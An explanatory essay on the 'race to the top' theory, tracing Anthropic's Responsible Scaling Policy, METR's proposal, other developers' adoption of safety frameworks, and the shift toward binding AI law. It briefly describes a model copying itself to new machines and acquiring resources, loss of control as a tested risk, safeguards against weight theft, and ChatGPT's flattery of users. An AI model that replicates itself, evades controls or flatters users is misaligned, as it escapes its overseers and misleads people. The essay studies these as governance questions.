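# The Race to the Top: Whether Frontier AI Developers Copy Each Other's Safety Practices

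## Safety frameworks and the idea of competition that raises standards

The race to the top is the theory that when one company building the most capable AI models holds itself to a higher safety standard, competition pushes its rivals to match it. The opposite fear is a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety because its rivals might. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the dispute a concrete case in September 2023, when it published a policy on severe risks and said it hoped other leading developers would adopt the same standard.

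Those developers, usually called frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. There is no official list. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute has seven outside experts grade company safety practices, covers nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI from the United States, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China, and Mistral from France. xAI now goes by SpaceXAI, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* notes, though the Index keeps the old name. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the US government's AI task force has met a slightly different group, six companies that signed an accord on AI: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia.

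The Institute's panel gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+, and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. So competing companies differ a good deal in how much safety work they do, or at least in how much of it they disclose.

Competition could lower safety. Testing can delay a release, and filters that catch dangerous requests use extra computing power and sometimes block harmless ones. A company that accepts these drawbacks alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and if the rival builds the dangerous model anyway, the careful company's restraint has done little to protect the public. A manager who expects rivals to think this way has reason to cut safety measures first. The Future of Life Institute publishes its grades partly to counter this incentive, hoping that a visible bad record will hurt a company.

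There are several versions of the argument that competition raises safety standards. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks competition and legal liability already give companies reason to make AI safe, according to 정 (2026), *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다*, in the Korean outlet iNews24. Anthropic's version is more specific and depends on a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing a model if the required protections are not ready. Under that promise, an unsolved safety problem blocks a company's next product, so the company has a commercial reason to solve it. Anthropic wrote that if all frontier developers made the promise, the result might be a race to the top in which "competitive incentives are directly channeled into solving safety problems." Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, says the company would like every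 frontier developer to adopt such a policy.

This argument explains why competition would help once everyone has made the promise, but not why a rival that has promised nothing would make one. A colleague of Anthropic's chief executive, introducing *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, described a looser process in which companies and countries build on each other's ideas. A policy could at least spread this way, but we need evidence to tell whether it does and how much of it adopters keep.

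### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test for and reduce severe risks from its models. The core of most frameworks is a conditional promise. As the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) roughly puts it, if a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain protections must be in place, and the company will delay the model if they aren't. Its author, Holden Karnofsky, helped develop the idea and privately urged companies to adopt it, so he writes as an advocate, but he is also fairly blunt about its limits.

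Anthropic (2023) produced the first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), with advice from ARC Evals, the testing group now named METR. The RSP sorts AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the US government's biosafety levels, which require stricter laboratories for more dangerous germs. Each level is separated from the next by a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger protections. One group of protections is meant to stop people from misusing a model through the company's own service, and the other is meant to stop thieves from copying its weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, and running it without safeguards.

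| Level | What the model can do | Protection of the weights | Conditions for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be of practical use | Security against opportunistic attackers | Ordinary good practice in 2023, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests |
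| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows a low level of ability to act on its own | Security that makes theft by criminals or terrorists unlikely, and theft by states expensive | Expert testers try to extract catastrophic help and fail; automated systems watch for misuse |
| ASL-4 and above | Anthropic promised a definition before it trained an ASL-3 model | Same promise | Same promise |

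Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2.

A safety threshold is of little use if a company learns about it only after a model has crossed it. Models gain ability during training, and thorough tests are slow, so Anthropic designed its tests to give an early warning. It promised to run them every three months and each time a model's "effective compute" grew fourfold. (Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted upward when better methods get more out of the same machines.) The warning was meant to come at one-sixth of the effective compute at which danger begins. If danger begins at 60 units, for example, the warning level is 10. A model tested at 9 units passes, and the next test, at 36, triggers the warning while the model is still well short of 60. This margin works only if someone can estimate where danger begins, which was guesswork in 2023 and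 has remained difficult.

After an alarm, Anthropic would switch on the next level's security and continue training if that security was ready. Otherwise, it would pause training and study the result. If the alarm proved oversensitive, Anthropic had to write new tests and update the policy before resuming. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the security was in place. If the model had already crossed the threshold, the company would lock down the weights, and its executives would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

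In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), Anthropic measured danger against what people could already learn from sources such as search engines, and it barred itself from counting other companies' models in that baseline. Otherwise the first reckless release would have excused all later ones, since each company could say that its own model added nothing new. A footnote explains that this was to avoid a "race to the bottom". But Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. This is a narrow competitor-contingent clause, a term that lets a company change its protections according to what its rivals do. In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky defends such clauses, arguing that a rule that binds only careful companies may give careless ones the lead.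 The version of the RSP that took effect in July 2026 has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Throughout, Anthropic wrote and ran the tests and interpreted the results. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's own governing bodies, and no outsider could force a pause.

### One case: helping a novice make a biological weapon

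Companies have described a model's ability to give expert advice on weapons in more detail than any other ability. Few people know how to make a biological weapon, and even fewer would want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would give people who want to make one the knowledge they lack.

Karnofsky's version of the threshold is unusually concrete. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model crosses the threshold if its advice gives that person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

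The most direct test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons would be to give it to half of a group of recruits and compare how many weapons each half produced. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes. They can set volunteers laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps but involve a harmless organism. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future AI over a chat service, to learn at which steps advice helps most. Most often, they ask the model difficult questions about biology. These question sets are inexpensive, and a model that fails them is unlikely to give good advice on weapons, but passing them doesn't show that a model is dangerous. As models improve and begin to pass, companies have to make decisions about them without knowing whether they are dangerous.

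Anthropic reached that point in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. By then the RSP defined the threshold as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The previous model had fallen clearly short. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did better on tasks about acquiring viruses, and that some outside testers told the company its behavior was different in kind from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold but could no longer rule it out, so it released the model under ASL-3 protections as a precaution. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4, launched at the same time, stayed at ASL-2.

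The protections covered misuse and theft, the two columns of the table. To prevent misuse, Anthropic trained separate AI models to read users' prompts and Claude's answers and to block a narrow class of content, at first only on biological weapons. It paid outside researchers to report ways around these filters. To prevent theft, it added more than 100 security controls, according to its *Activating ASL-3 Protections*. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because the model's weights are so large, this limit makes copying them slow and easier to catch. Anthropic conceded that the filters would sometimes block legitimate questions and would add to computing costs.

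The protections were ready, so no pause followed. The episode is decent evidence that a framework can get safeguards built before they are needed, though most of what outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic. It does not show what a company does when the safeguards are late. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that several companies, not just Anthropic, added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices.

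### What "adoption" can mean

Other companies could be said to have "adopted" Anthropic's approach in at least four different senses. Much of the disagreement about the race to the top comes from people counting different things as adoption.

Publishing a safety framework is the easiest practice to check from outside. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) listed twelve companies with a framework, including xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the Korean company Naver. Many of them had promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Z.ai.

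A company can make specific commitments in a safety framework. Of the twelve frameworks METR reviewed, nine had capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development. The wording of these commitments matters as much as the number of frameworks that include them, because companies that have all published frameworks can commit to different things. Anthropic and OpenAI had specified in advance which protections went with which threshold. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework named thresholds and listed possible protections, but, as Karnofsky pointed out, it left the company to decide case by case how to match them.

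Outsiders see much less of how a company carries out its promises than of the promises themselves, and often they know only what the company chooses to tell them. In a review of the RSP's first year, which it keeps on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin, because its methods could not support a confident estimate. Anthropic judged the added risk minimal, which may well be right, but within a year it had found that it did not know how to keep the margin, one of the RSP's most precise promises.

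Counting published frameworks can also miss safety practices that developers have in place. For example, the Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with some useful arrangements for responding to incidents, although the company has no published framework.

Finally, a company can keep a commitment even when doing so delays a product, reduces revenue or lets a rival pull ahead. Observers can learn little about whether a company would do this from a promise that has never required such a sacrifice. The Institute reported in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, Anthropic in its February 2026 rewrite of the RSP. All four have published frameworks and still update them, so a count of documents would include them as adopters despite their retreat on the pause commitment.

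### Three positions

Three positions on whether competition raises safety standards are distinct enough to test, although the people in the debate don't all fit neatly into one. Karnofsky, for example, hoped that conditional commitments would start a race to the top, but wrote in the same essay that voluntary commitments should not be expected to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

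Supporters of the race to the top believe that a developer that puts safety first and stays competitive can set practices that its rivals adopt.

Supporters of regulation argue that voluntary adoption spreads some safety practices to some companies and then stalls, so only a legal minimum can bring in the rest.

The strategy's harshest critics argue that a safety-focused company at the frontier speeds up the race and makes it more respectable, and so adds more danger than its good example removes.

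## The case that a safety-focused developer pulls its rivals up

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, links the theory to his reasons for leaving OpenAI, where he was vice president of research, at the end of 2020. After many discussions there about how the company should build and release powerful AI, he came to think that trying to change someone else's vision is mostly wasted effort. In a November 2024 interview, published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he recommends leaving with a few trusted people to run a "clean experiment". He thinks that if the new company attracts good staff and stays competitive, others will copy it, and that its example will influence them more than arguments from inside could.

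Amodei gave that account nearly four years after he left, and by then the meaning of "race to the top" had changed. Anthropic's September 2023 version depended on a shared commitment to pause. A looser version appeared less than two months later in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*. By the Fridman interview, the phrase covered any good practice started by one company, whichever it was, and adopted by others. He said the aim was "setting things up so that all of us can be the good guy."

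In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, that the approach had worked. According to CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said Anthropic was first with an RSP and that within a few months "the other companies all followed suit." The word "all" was too strong, because four months earlier, when Anthropic's policy was already fourteen months old, he had told Fridman that OpenAI and Google had adopted similar policies but other companies still had none.

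### METR's proposal

Anthropic did not invent the kind of policy it hoped its rivals would copy. It credited METR, which was advising several organizations on the idea and published its own proposal a week after the RSP came out. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the name covers any company's policy of this type. METR thought a good one should answer five questions:

- Which test results would show that it is, or might well be, unsafe to build more capable models?
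- Which protections does the company need in order to contain the risk?
- How will it test, so that it catches the warning signs in time?
- Will it pause if the protections aren't ready?
- How can outsiders check that it keeps its word, and what stops it from rewriting the policy in a hurry or in secret?

One of METR's examples was a model capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning it could acquire resources, copy itself to new machines and adapt to the conditions there. METR argued that until society can shut such programs down, a developer needs very good security to handle one safely. It said a developer without that security should restrict the model to extremely secure settings, pause development, or both.

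METR designed responsible scaling policies to be easy to agree to. People who think AI may soon be extremely dangerous get a promise to stop when the danger appears. People who think the worry is premature give up very little unless they turn out to be wrong when the models are tested. The AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman made much the same point in *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023) and also expected commitments to help other companies act well. Being easy to agree to helps a policy spread, but it also makes early adoption weak evidence of anything, because a company can sign up years before the promise constrains it much.

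### How a practice could pass from one company to another

Amodei's favorite example is interpretability, research into what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. One of Anthropic's first teams, led by cofounder Chris Olah, worked on it and published the results, although the work had no commercial use for three or four years. Other companies then took it up. Amodei told the Lex Fridman Podcast that some were inspired by the work and others worried about looking less responsible than Anthropic. Recruits often named interpretability as a reason for joining, and he asked them to tell that to the companies they had turned down. He said those companies soon had interpretability teams as well.

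This is Amodei's own account of his company's influence, and it probably gives Anthropic too much credit. In the same interview he describes his group at OpenAI as already "heavy on interpretability", so OpenAI, at least, did not learn of interpretability from Anthropic. But his account includes several ways for a practice to spread, and each could fail for different reasons.

A company that doesn't want a safety measure can claim it is impossible or would ruin the product, and that claim is hard to rebut while nobody has tried it. Once a competitor runs the measure on a popular product, the excuse is gone. The competitor can also explain how it did it. At the British summit, Amodei reported that he had spent 10 to 20 percent of his time on the RSP for three months, and that a cofounder had spent half of theirs. He advised other companies to build safety deadlines into their product plans,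 so that a missed deadline would delay a launch.

80,000 Hours' 2025 interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* lists finding "cheap, practical safety measures other companies might adopt" among the ways a frontier company can reduce risk.

By running filters against weapons advice, Anthropic shows its rivals that a company can do this and stay in business. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes the work involved. Engineers had to fit the filters into production systems and keep their cost down, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners that sell Claude on their own platforms had to run the filters too. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have done all this without something like the RSP, though he is unsure that the result justified the effort. But Anthropic can't demonstrate measures that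 it can't manage itself, and it now warns that the protections it had planned for more capable models may be impossible without collective action. Demonstration therefore favors measures that a company can manage on its own, which may not be the most important ones.

A company may copy a rival's safety practice to avoid embarrassment. "No one wants to look like the irresponsible actor," Amodei told Fridman. When one company publishes a practice, journalists, researchers and officials can ask the others why they don't have it, and adopting it may be the easiest way to end the questions. Karnofsky also relies on embarrassment, but he means the embarrassment of missing a standard the company set for itself. The first kind could lead to the second, because a company that publishes a safety framework only to look respectable still gives its critics a standard to hold it to. It may end up doing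 work it never intended, though it could also write a framework too vague to violate. Amodei wants companies to copy the substance and not just the appearance, and he trusts researchers to know the difference.

Amodei's theory depends partly on people who stay at rival companies and argue for safety practices, although he left OpenAI because arguing from inside seemed unproductive. He told Fridman that when Anthropic published the RSP, individuals at other companies pushed harder for something similar. The RSP plausibly helped them. An employee who proposes a pause commitment that no company has made is asking her managers to take a risk alone. After September 2023, she could show them a competitor's policy and point out that the competitor was still growing. But these conversations happen in private, and Amodei named no person or company.

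Amodei expects customers, the public and job applicants to favor a company whose practices appeal to them, and he expects rivals to copy those practices to win these people back. He accepts that this copying removes the company's commercial advantage, and concludes that Anthropic then has "to invent some new thing" that others aren't doing. On this view, the leader has to keep finding new practices and stay commercially strong, since a careful company with a poor product would attract neither customers nor imitators. This is a large part of the supporters' answer to why a company so worried about AI should build it at all.

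An early episode suggests that this kind of competition does not lead rivals to delay releases. Amodei told CFR that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months, shortly before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, partly because it wasn't sure it wanted to be the company that started a race. He thinks the delay had real commercial consequences. It may have been the right decision, but the race started anyway, and the delay gave rivals nothing they would want to copy.

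In 2023, METR saw companies' safety policies as a possible model for lawmakers. A legislature that wants to require safety tests must decide which tests to require, how often to run them, and what should follow from the results. Nobody had much experience with these decisions, and METR thought companies could gain it faster than governments. It hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, so that outsiders could compare and criticize the policies while the companies learned by following them. Regulators could eventually start from practices that had worked in real use and hire the people who had carried them out. METR expected outsiders to seek higher standards than the companies had chosen for themselves.

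Amodei has another reason for wanting laws to follow practice. He told Fridman that if a clumsy law makes companies hire ten lawyers and run pointless tests on harmless models, people will conclude that the risks are nonsense and could turn against regulation for good.

Companies that have adopted a safety practice may still oppose a law requiring it. In the one case Amodei discusses, OpenAI and Google had already adopted policies similar to the RSP, but by his account they firmly opposed SB 1047, a California bill that shared some key ideas with the RSP. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

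### What the designers wanted

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, with the RSP as his main job, and led the work on the February 2026 rewrite. On the day it came out, he described three goals he had held for such policies since helping METR develop the idea in 2023.

The first was pressure on the company itself. If a company has said that a model with a certain ability is unsafe without certain protections, it should try hard to have them ready, because falling short would be embarrassing. The second was a testbed for regulation, since governments can more easily require a protection that many developers already use or at least endorse. Karnofsky hoped that if the political will for regulation proved strong, governments would treat company practices as a minimum and build on them. If it proved weak, the voluntary practices might be the best anyone could get. The third was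 common knowledge of the risks. Companies would connect their tests to specific ways AI could cause harm, and more people would be able to tell whether the models were becoming dangerous.

Only the second of these clearly depends on rivals adopting the policy, since the first could succeed at Anthropic even if no other company copied it. So evidence that the RSP improved Anthropic's safeguards doesn't by itself show that it improved other companies' safeguards. Anthropic's own list of its original aims is slightly different, with a race to the top as a separate item alongside the internal pressure and the consensus about risks.

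Karnofsky adds that a substantial voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal. He did not rule out that a few developers far ahead of the rest might slow down somewhat, but he thinks it is a bad idea to get responsible companies to slow down alone.

The documents from the time partly support him. METR's proposal included a clause about competitors, broader than the one Anthropic adopted. Under it, a developer could continue scaling if it thought the risks from its rivals' scaling were unacceptably high and had exhausted its other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

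But METR also wanted developers to be prepared to pause, and some supporters put that first. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, titled his 2023 defense of responsible scaling policies *RSPs are pauses done right*. A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that Karnofsky's Carnegie essay promised delays "if needed" and did not say there that the promise lapsed if other companies carried on. The commenter grants that the essay discusses escape clauses elsewhere. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

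The disagreement affects what would count as success. If the pause commitment was the most important part of the policy, the race has failed if rivals copy everything else but not that. If Karnofsky is right, tests, filters and public reports may be enough. The drawback of his version is that without a firm commitment to pause, an unsolved safety problem no longer blocks the next product, and most of the pressure on developers has to come from embarrassment.

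### Why supporters also want laws

None of the theory's main proponents claims that competition makes law unnecessary. METR's original text on responsible scaling policies (RSPs), preserved as *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Practices*, opens by calling them "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of catastrophe. Some readers worried that METR was offering RSPs as a substitute for regulation. A month later, METR rewrote the passage to say that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. A few days after that, at the British summit, Amodei called RSPs a prototype for regulation and said they were not a substitute for it.

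Amodei gave Fridman two reasons why voluntary safety plans aren't enough. First, some dangers would still reach the public if three out of five companies acted safely and the other two didn't. Second, he doesn't think anyone should trust companies, including Anthropic, to keep voluntary plans when nobody is watching them. He wanted action in 2025 and said he would start to worry if the year ended without any. By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was calling for binding rules.

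A few holdouts therefore don't refute the theory as METR and Amodei hold it. METR and Amodei differ from the supporters of regulation mainly in how much they expect from the voluntary period, which they think can spread useful protections before any law exists and make the eventual laws better. The position is reasonable but hard to disprove, because its supporters can count every adoption as a success and every refusal as a reason for legislation.

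### What should happen if the theory is right

METR hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, which is the easiest prediction to check. It also expected criticism and experience to improve the policies. If so, later versions should be stricter or at least more workable, and companies should not converge on the weakest policy.

| Mechanism | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
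|---|---|---|
| Showing that it can be done | Rivals adopt a measure soon after one company has run it on a popular product | Rivals go on calling the measure impractical |
| Embarrassment | Companies respond to unfavorable comparisons and keep promises that outsiders can check | Companies with bad grades don't change, or publish promises too vague to break |
| Help for people inside rivals | Employees cite another company's practice and win the argument | Employees cite it and lose, or leave |
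| Commercial advantage | Recruits and customers choose the safer company, and rivals adopt its practices to compete for them | Companies without the practice hire and sell just as well |
| A model for lawmakers | Laws borrow from company practice, and companies that have the practice accept them | Companies that have the practice oppose laws requiring it |

Even a quick and widespread change would not prove that Anthropic caused it. *Two Anthropics*, Dubach's 2026 essay on the company, notes that pressure from regulators on the whole industry could also explain why rivals have similar safety frameworks. That pressure began early. METR's proposal cites a speech by Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, and a press release from a California state senator, both of which discussed responsible scaling. METR and Karnofsky were also taking the idea directly to companies, so a rival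 could have adopted it on their advice without being influenced by Anthropic.

The best evidence would come from practices that no government had requested and no nonprofit had promoted to the whole industry. If rivals adopted one of those practices soon after Anthropic did, and their employees said they were following Anthropic's example, the adoption would be hard to explain any other way. Copying in the other direction would also be evidence, since Amodei says that Anthropic sometimes follows its rivals.

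The theory also suggests that adoption should stall at a company none of whose critics, recruits or customers care about safety, because embarrassment and commercial advantage would not work there. Safety advocates inside a company also need managers who care what those groups think. A developer that hires from a different pool of researchers, or sells mainly to customers who want the cheapest capable model, would face little of this pressure.

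## The case that voluntary spread stops short without law

A developer that feels little pressure from critics, recruits or customers can ignore its rivals' good practices for years. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thinks this is why a race to the top can't be enough. In an April 2025 post in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, he accepted that competition can improve safety, but said that creating pressure to be safer is different from making sure nobody acts unsafely. He called the second task, getting every relevant developer to adopt safe enough practices, the "adoption problem."

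Adler had a recent example of competition working. ChatGPT had become so flattering that users complained, and OpenAI's chief executive promised to start fixing it that day. Anthropic had trustworthiness problems of its own, and Adler expected that whichever company found a fix first would push the other to find one quickly. Rinehart (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has given companies powerful incentives to build better alignment tools, which help get models to behave as intended.

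This is plausible for faults that users notice. Someone who asks a chatbot about a bad business plan is worse off if it flatters them. But they see no benefit from a filter that keeps a stranger from getting weapons advice, and they lose a little whenever it blocks a harmless question. Most victims of a catastrophe would never have bought anything from the company that caused it, so customers give companies much less reason to prevent one than to fix the faults users notice.

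Competition can also hurt a careful company. *Adapting financial regulation's institutional model*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that such a company may lose both customers and the investors who pay for its next model. The essay proposes an industry body that could make rules for its members, such as requiring all of them to have experts attack a model before its release. Adler wanted a set of minimum safety practices for every frontier developer, in addition to the race to the top.

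### How much two holdouts matter

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose ten developers each have a 2 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The probability that all ten get through a year safely is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 0.82, so the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 18 percent.

Now suppose eight of them adopt practices that cut each one's chance to 0.2 percent, and two refuse. The probability of a safe year becomes 0.998⁸ × 0.98², or about 0.945, which leaves a 5.5 percent chance of catastrophe.

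| Invented scenario | Yearly chance of at least one catastrophe | Two holdouts' share of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at 2% | 18.3% | No holdouts yet |
| Eight at 0.2%, two holdouts at 2% | 5.5% | About 71% |
| Eight at zero, two holdouts at 2% | 4.0% | All of it |
| Eight at 0.2%, two holdouts with weaker models at 0.5% | 2.6% | About 38% |
| All ten at 0.2% | 2.0% | No holdouts left |

Once the eight have adopted the practices, they can do little more by themselves. Even if they eliminated their own risk, the total would still be about 4 percent. Persuading or forcing the two holdouts to adopt the practices too would lower the total to about 2 percent.

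But the same numbers are also fairly favorable to the race to the top. Voluntary adoption by eight developers removed almost 13 percentage points of risk, and a law that brought in the other two would remove only 3.5 more. Whether that extra risk is tolerable depends partly on how long it lasts. A risk of 5.5 percent a year comes to about 43 percent over a decade, compared with about 18 percent if all ten developers adopt.

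The result also depends on how capable the holdouts' models are. If their models are weak enough that each holdout has only a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, most of the remaining risk comes from the eight careful companies, and strengthening those companies' practices may matter more than extending them to the holdouts. The holdouts' models may not stay that weak, because a holdout that trails the leaders by a year will have the leaders' current abilities a year from now. Society may also have better defenses by then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly. If he is right, careful companies reduce the danger from the holdouts' models as well as from their own.

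Real developers' risks also aren't independent. If they all rely on the same flawed test, their failures will tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one catastrophe will be lower than the table suggests. The table doesn't give a real estimate of the danger, but it shows why a high rate of adoption can leave most of the remaining risk in place.

### Anthropic's move toward binding rules

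Until 2026, Anthropic mostly asked lawmakers for transparency. Amodei explains in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the worst risks would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules would probably have missed the most important dangers. He argues that disclosure would at least produce evidence for better laws later. Anthropic therefore supported bills in California and New York in 2025 that required disclosure.

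Amodei now thinks transparency is no longer enough. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he says showed frontier models pose real cybersecurity risks, and he expects biological risks to follow. He compares AI to aircraft, which the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates. He wants qualified third parties to test the most powerful models and the government to have the power to block or reverse a release that presents unacceptable risks.

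Alongside the essay, Anthropic (2026) published a legislative proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

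Each company would publish a safety framework, follow it, and certify every year that it had done so. It would also publish a system card (a document reporting a model's safety tests and protections) with each significant new model, and a report on its overall risks at least every six months. Anthropic already publishes all these documents, so the larger change for it would be that others could punish it for misleading statements or missing tests.

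Within six months of the law's passage, each company would also have to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, work with the company's most capable models, and publish a review that includes any disagreements. Companies might shop around for the most lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Anthropic admits that a mature field of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet.

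The proposal is least definite about how to stop a dangerous model. In the version Anthropic describes most fully, a government agency could act if a company skipped a required report or evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time and access, or if the assessments found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent political abuse, Congress could require the agency to go to court first and bar it from acting on its own estimate of the risk.

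Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that Anthropic also asked Congress not to override state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one. A draft bill that Anthropic later circulated among lawmakers, and that Politico published in October, fell short of that standard. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes the bill's narrow conditions for blocking a model. The risk had to be foreseeable and imminent, it had to involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and the Commerce Department had to persuade a federal court.

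The June proposal included going to court as an option, but other parts of the draft are harder to reconcile with that proposal. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that states could no longer suspend a model over catastrophic risks. He considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Anthropic promised to revise the wording on state laws, and its head of federal affairs said the draft didn't include everything the company would like to see passed (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Even so, a company's published principles are an imperfect guide to the law it will ask for.

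The clearest sign of a change in Anthropic's thinking came in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Under the original theory, competition would spread this new practice once Anthropic set the example. Amodei did describe the plan as encouraging a race to the top, but in the same essay he called on governments to require other frontier companies to match it. He also said that limits on the pace of AI progress would need coordination across the industry, some of which is legally difficult without government support.

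In his November essay, Amodei adds law to his theory of how safety spreads but keeps the competitive part. He still calls the forces behind the race to the top "very strong", and he proposes five principles for legislation, including mandatory embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. He says federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

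Other companies have endorsed federal rules in general terms. OpenAI published its own blueprint in June 2026, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. But the companies disagree about particular bills. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagreed with other large technology companies over a Massachusetts proposal requiring large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months. OpenAI preferred annual audits, as in an Illinois bill, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

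### Objections to relying on law

Amodei concedes that Congress can take several years to act, and that early steps by policymakers are at least a year behind the technology. In September 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said that only one federal AI safety bill had any chance before 2027. At the end of November, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) described American legislation as largely stalled, but suggested that the incoming Democratic Congress might change that. A voluntary practice can start as soon as one company decides to adopt it, but it can still take a long time to reach the others. Adler pointed out that Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic published its own.

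Governments can also act quickly without a new law, though not necessarily well. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model. LawAI, a legal research group, writes that this amounted to ordering Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public, and that the White House had abruptly created a licensing system for frontier AI. It concludes that federal legislation is urgently needed. If LawAI is right, waiting for Congress leaves holdouts free to ignore other developers' safety practices and also exposes companies to sudden decisions by officials.

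A law can also lock in the wrong practice. Amodei says Anthropic has seen this on a small scale with the RSP, where a rigid list of requirements can put 95 percent of the compliance effort into things that turn out to matter very little, while leaving out some of the biggest risks. A statute is much harder to rewrite than a company policy. Even a simple numerical threshold can go out of date. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, it called the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations an acceptable starting point but warned that it might not cover some powerful models. Anthropic's own proposal the next year set the threshold at a tenth of that.

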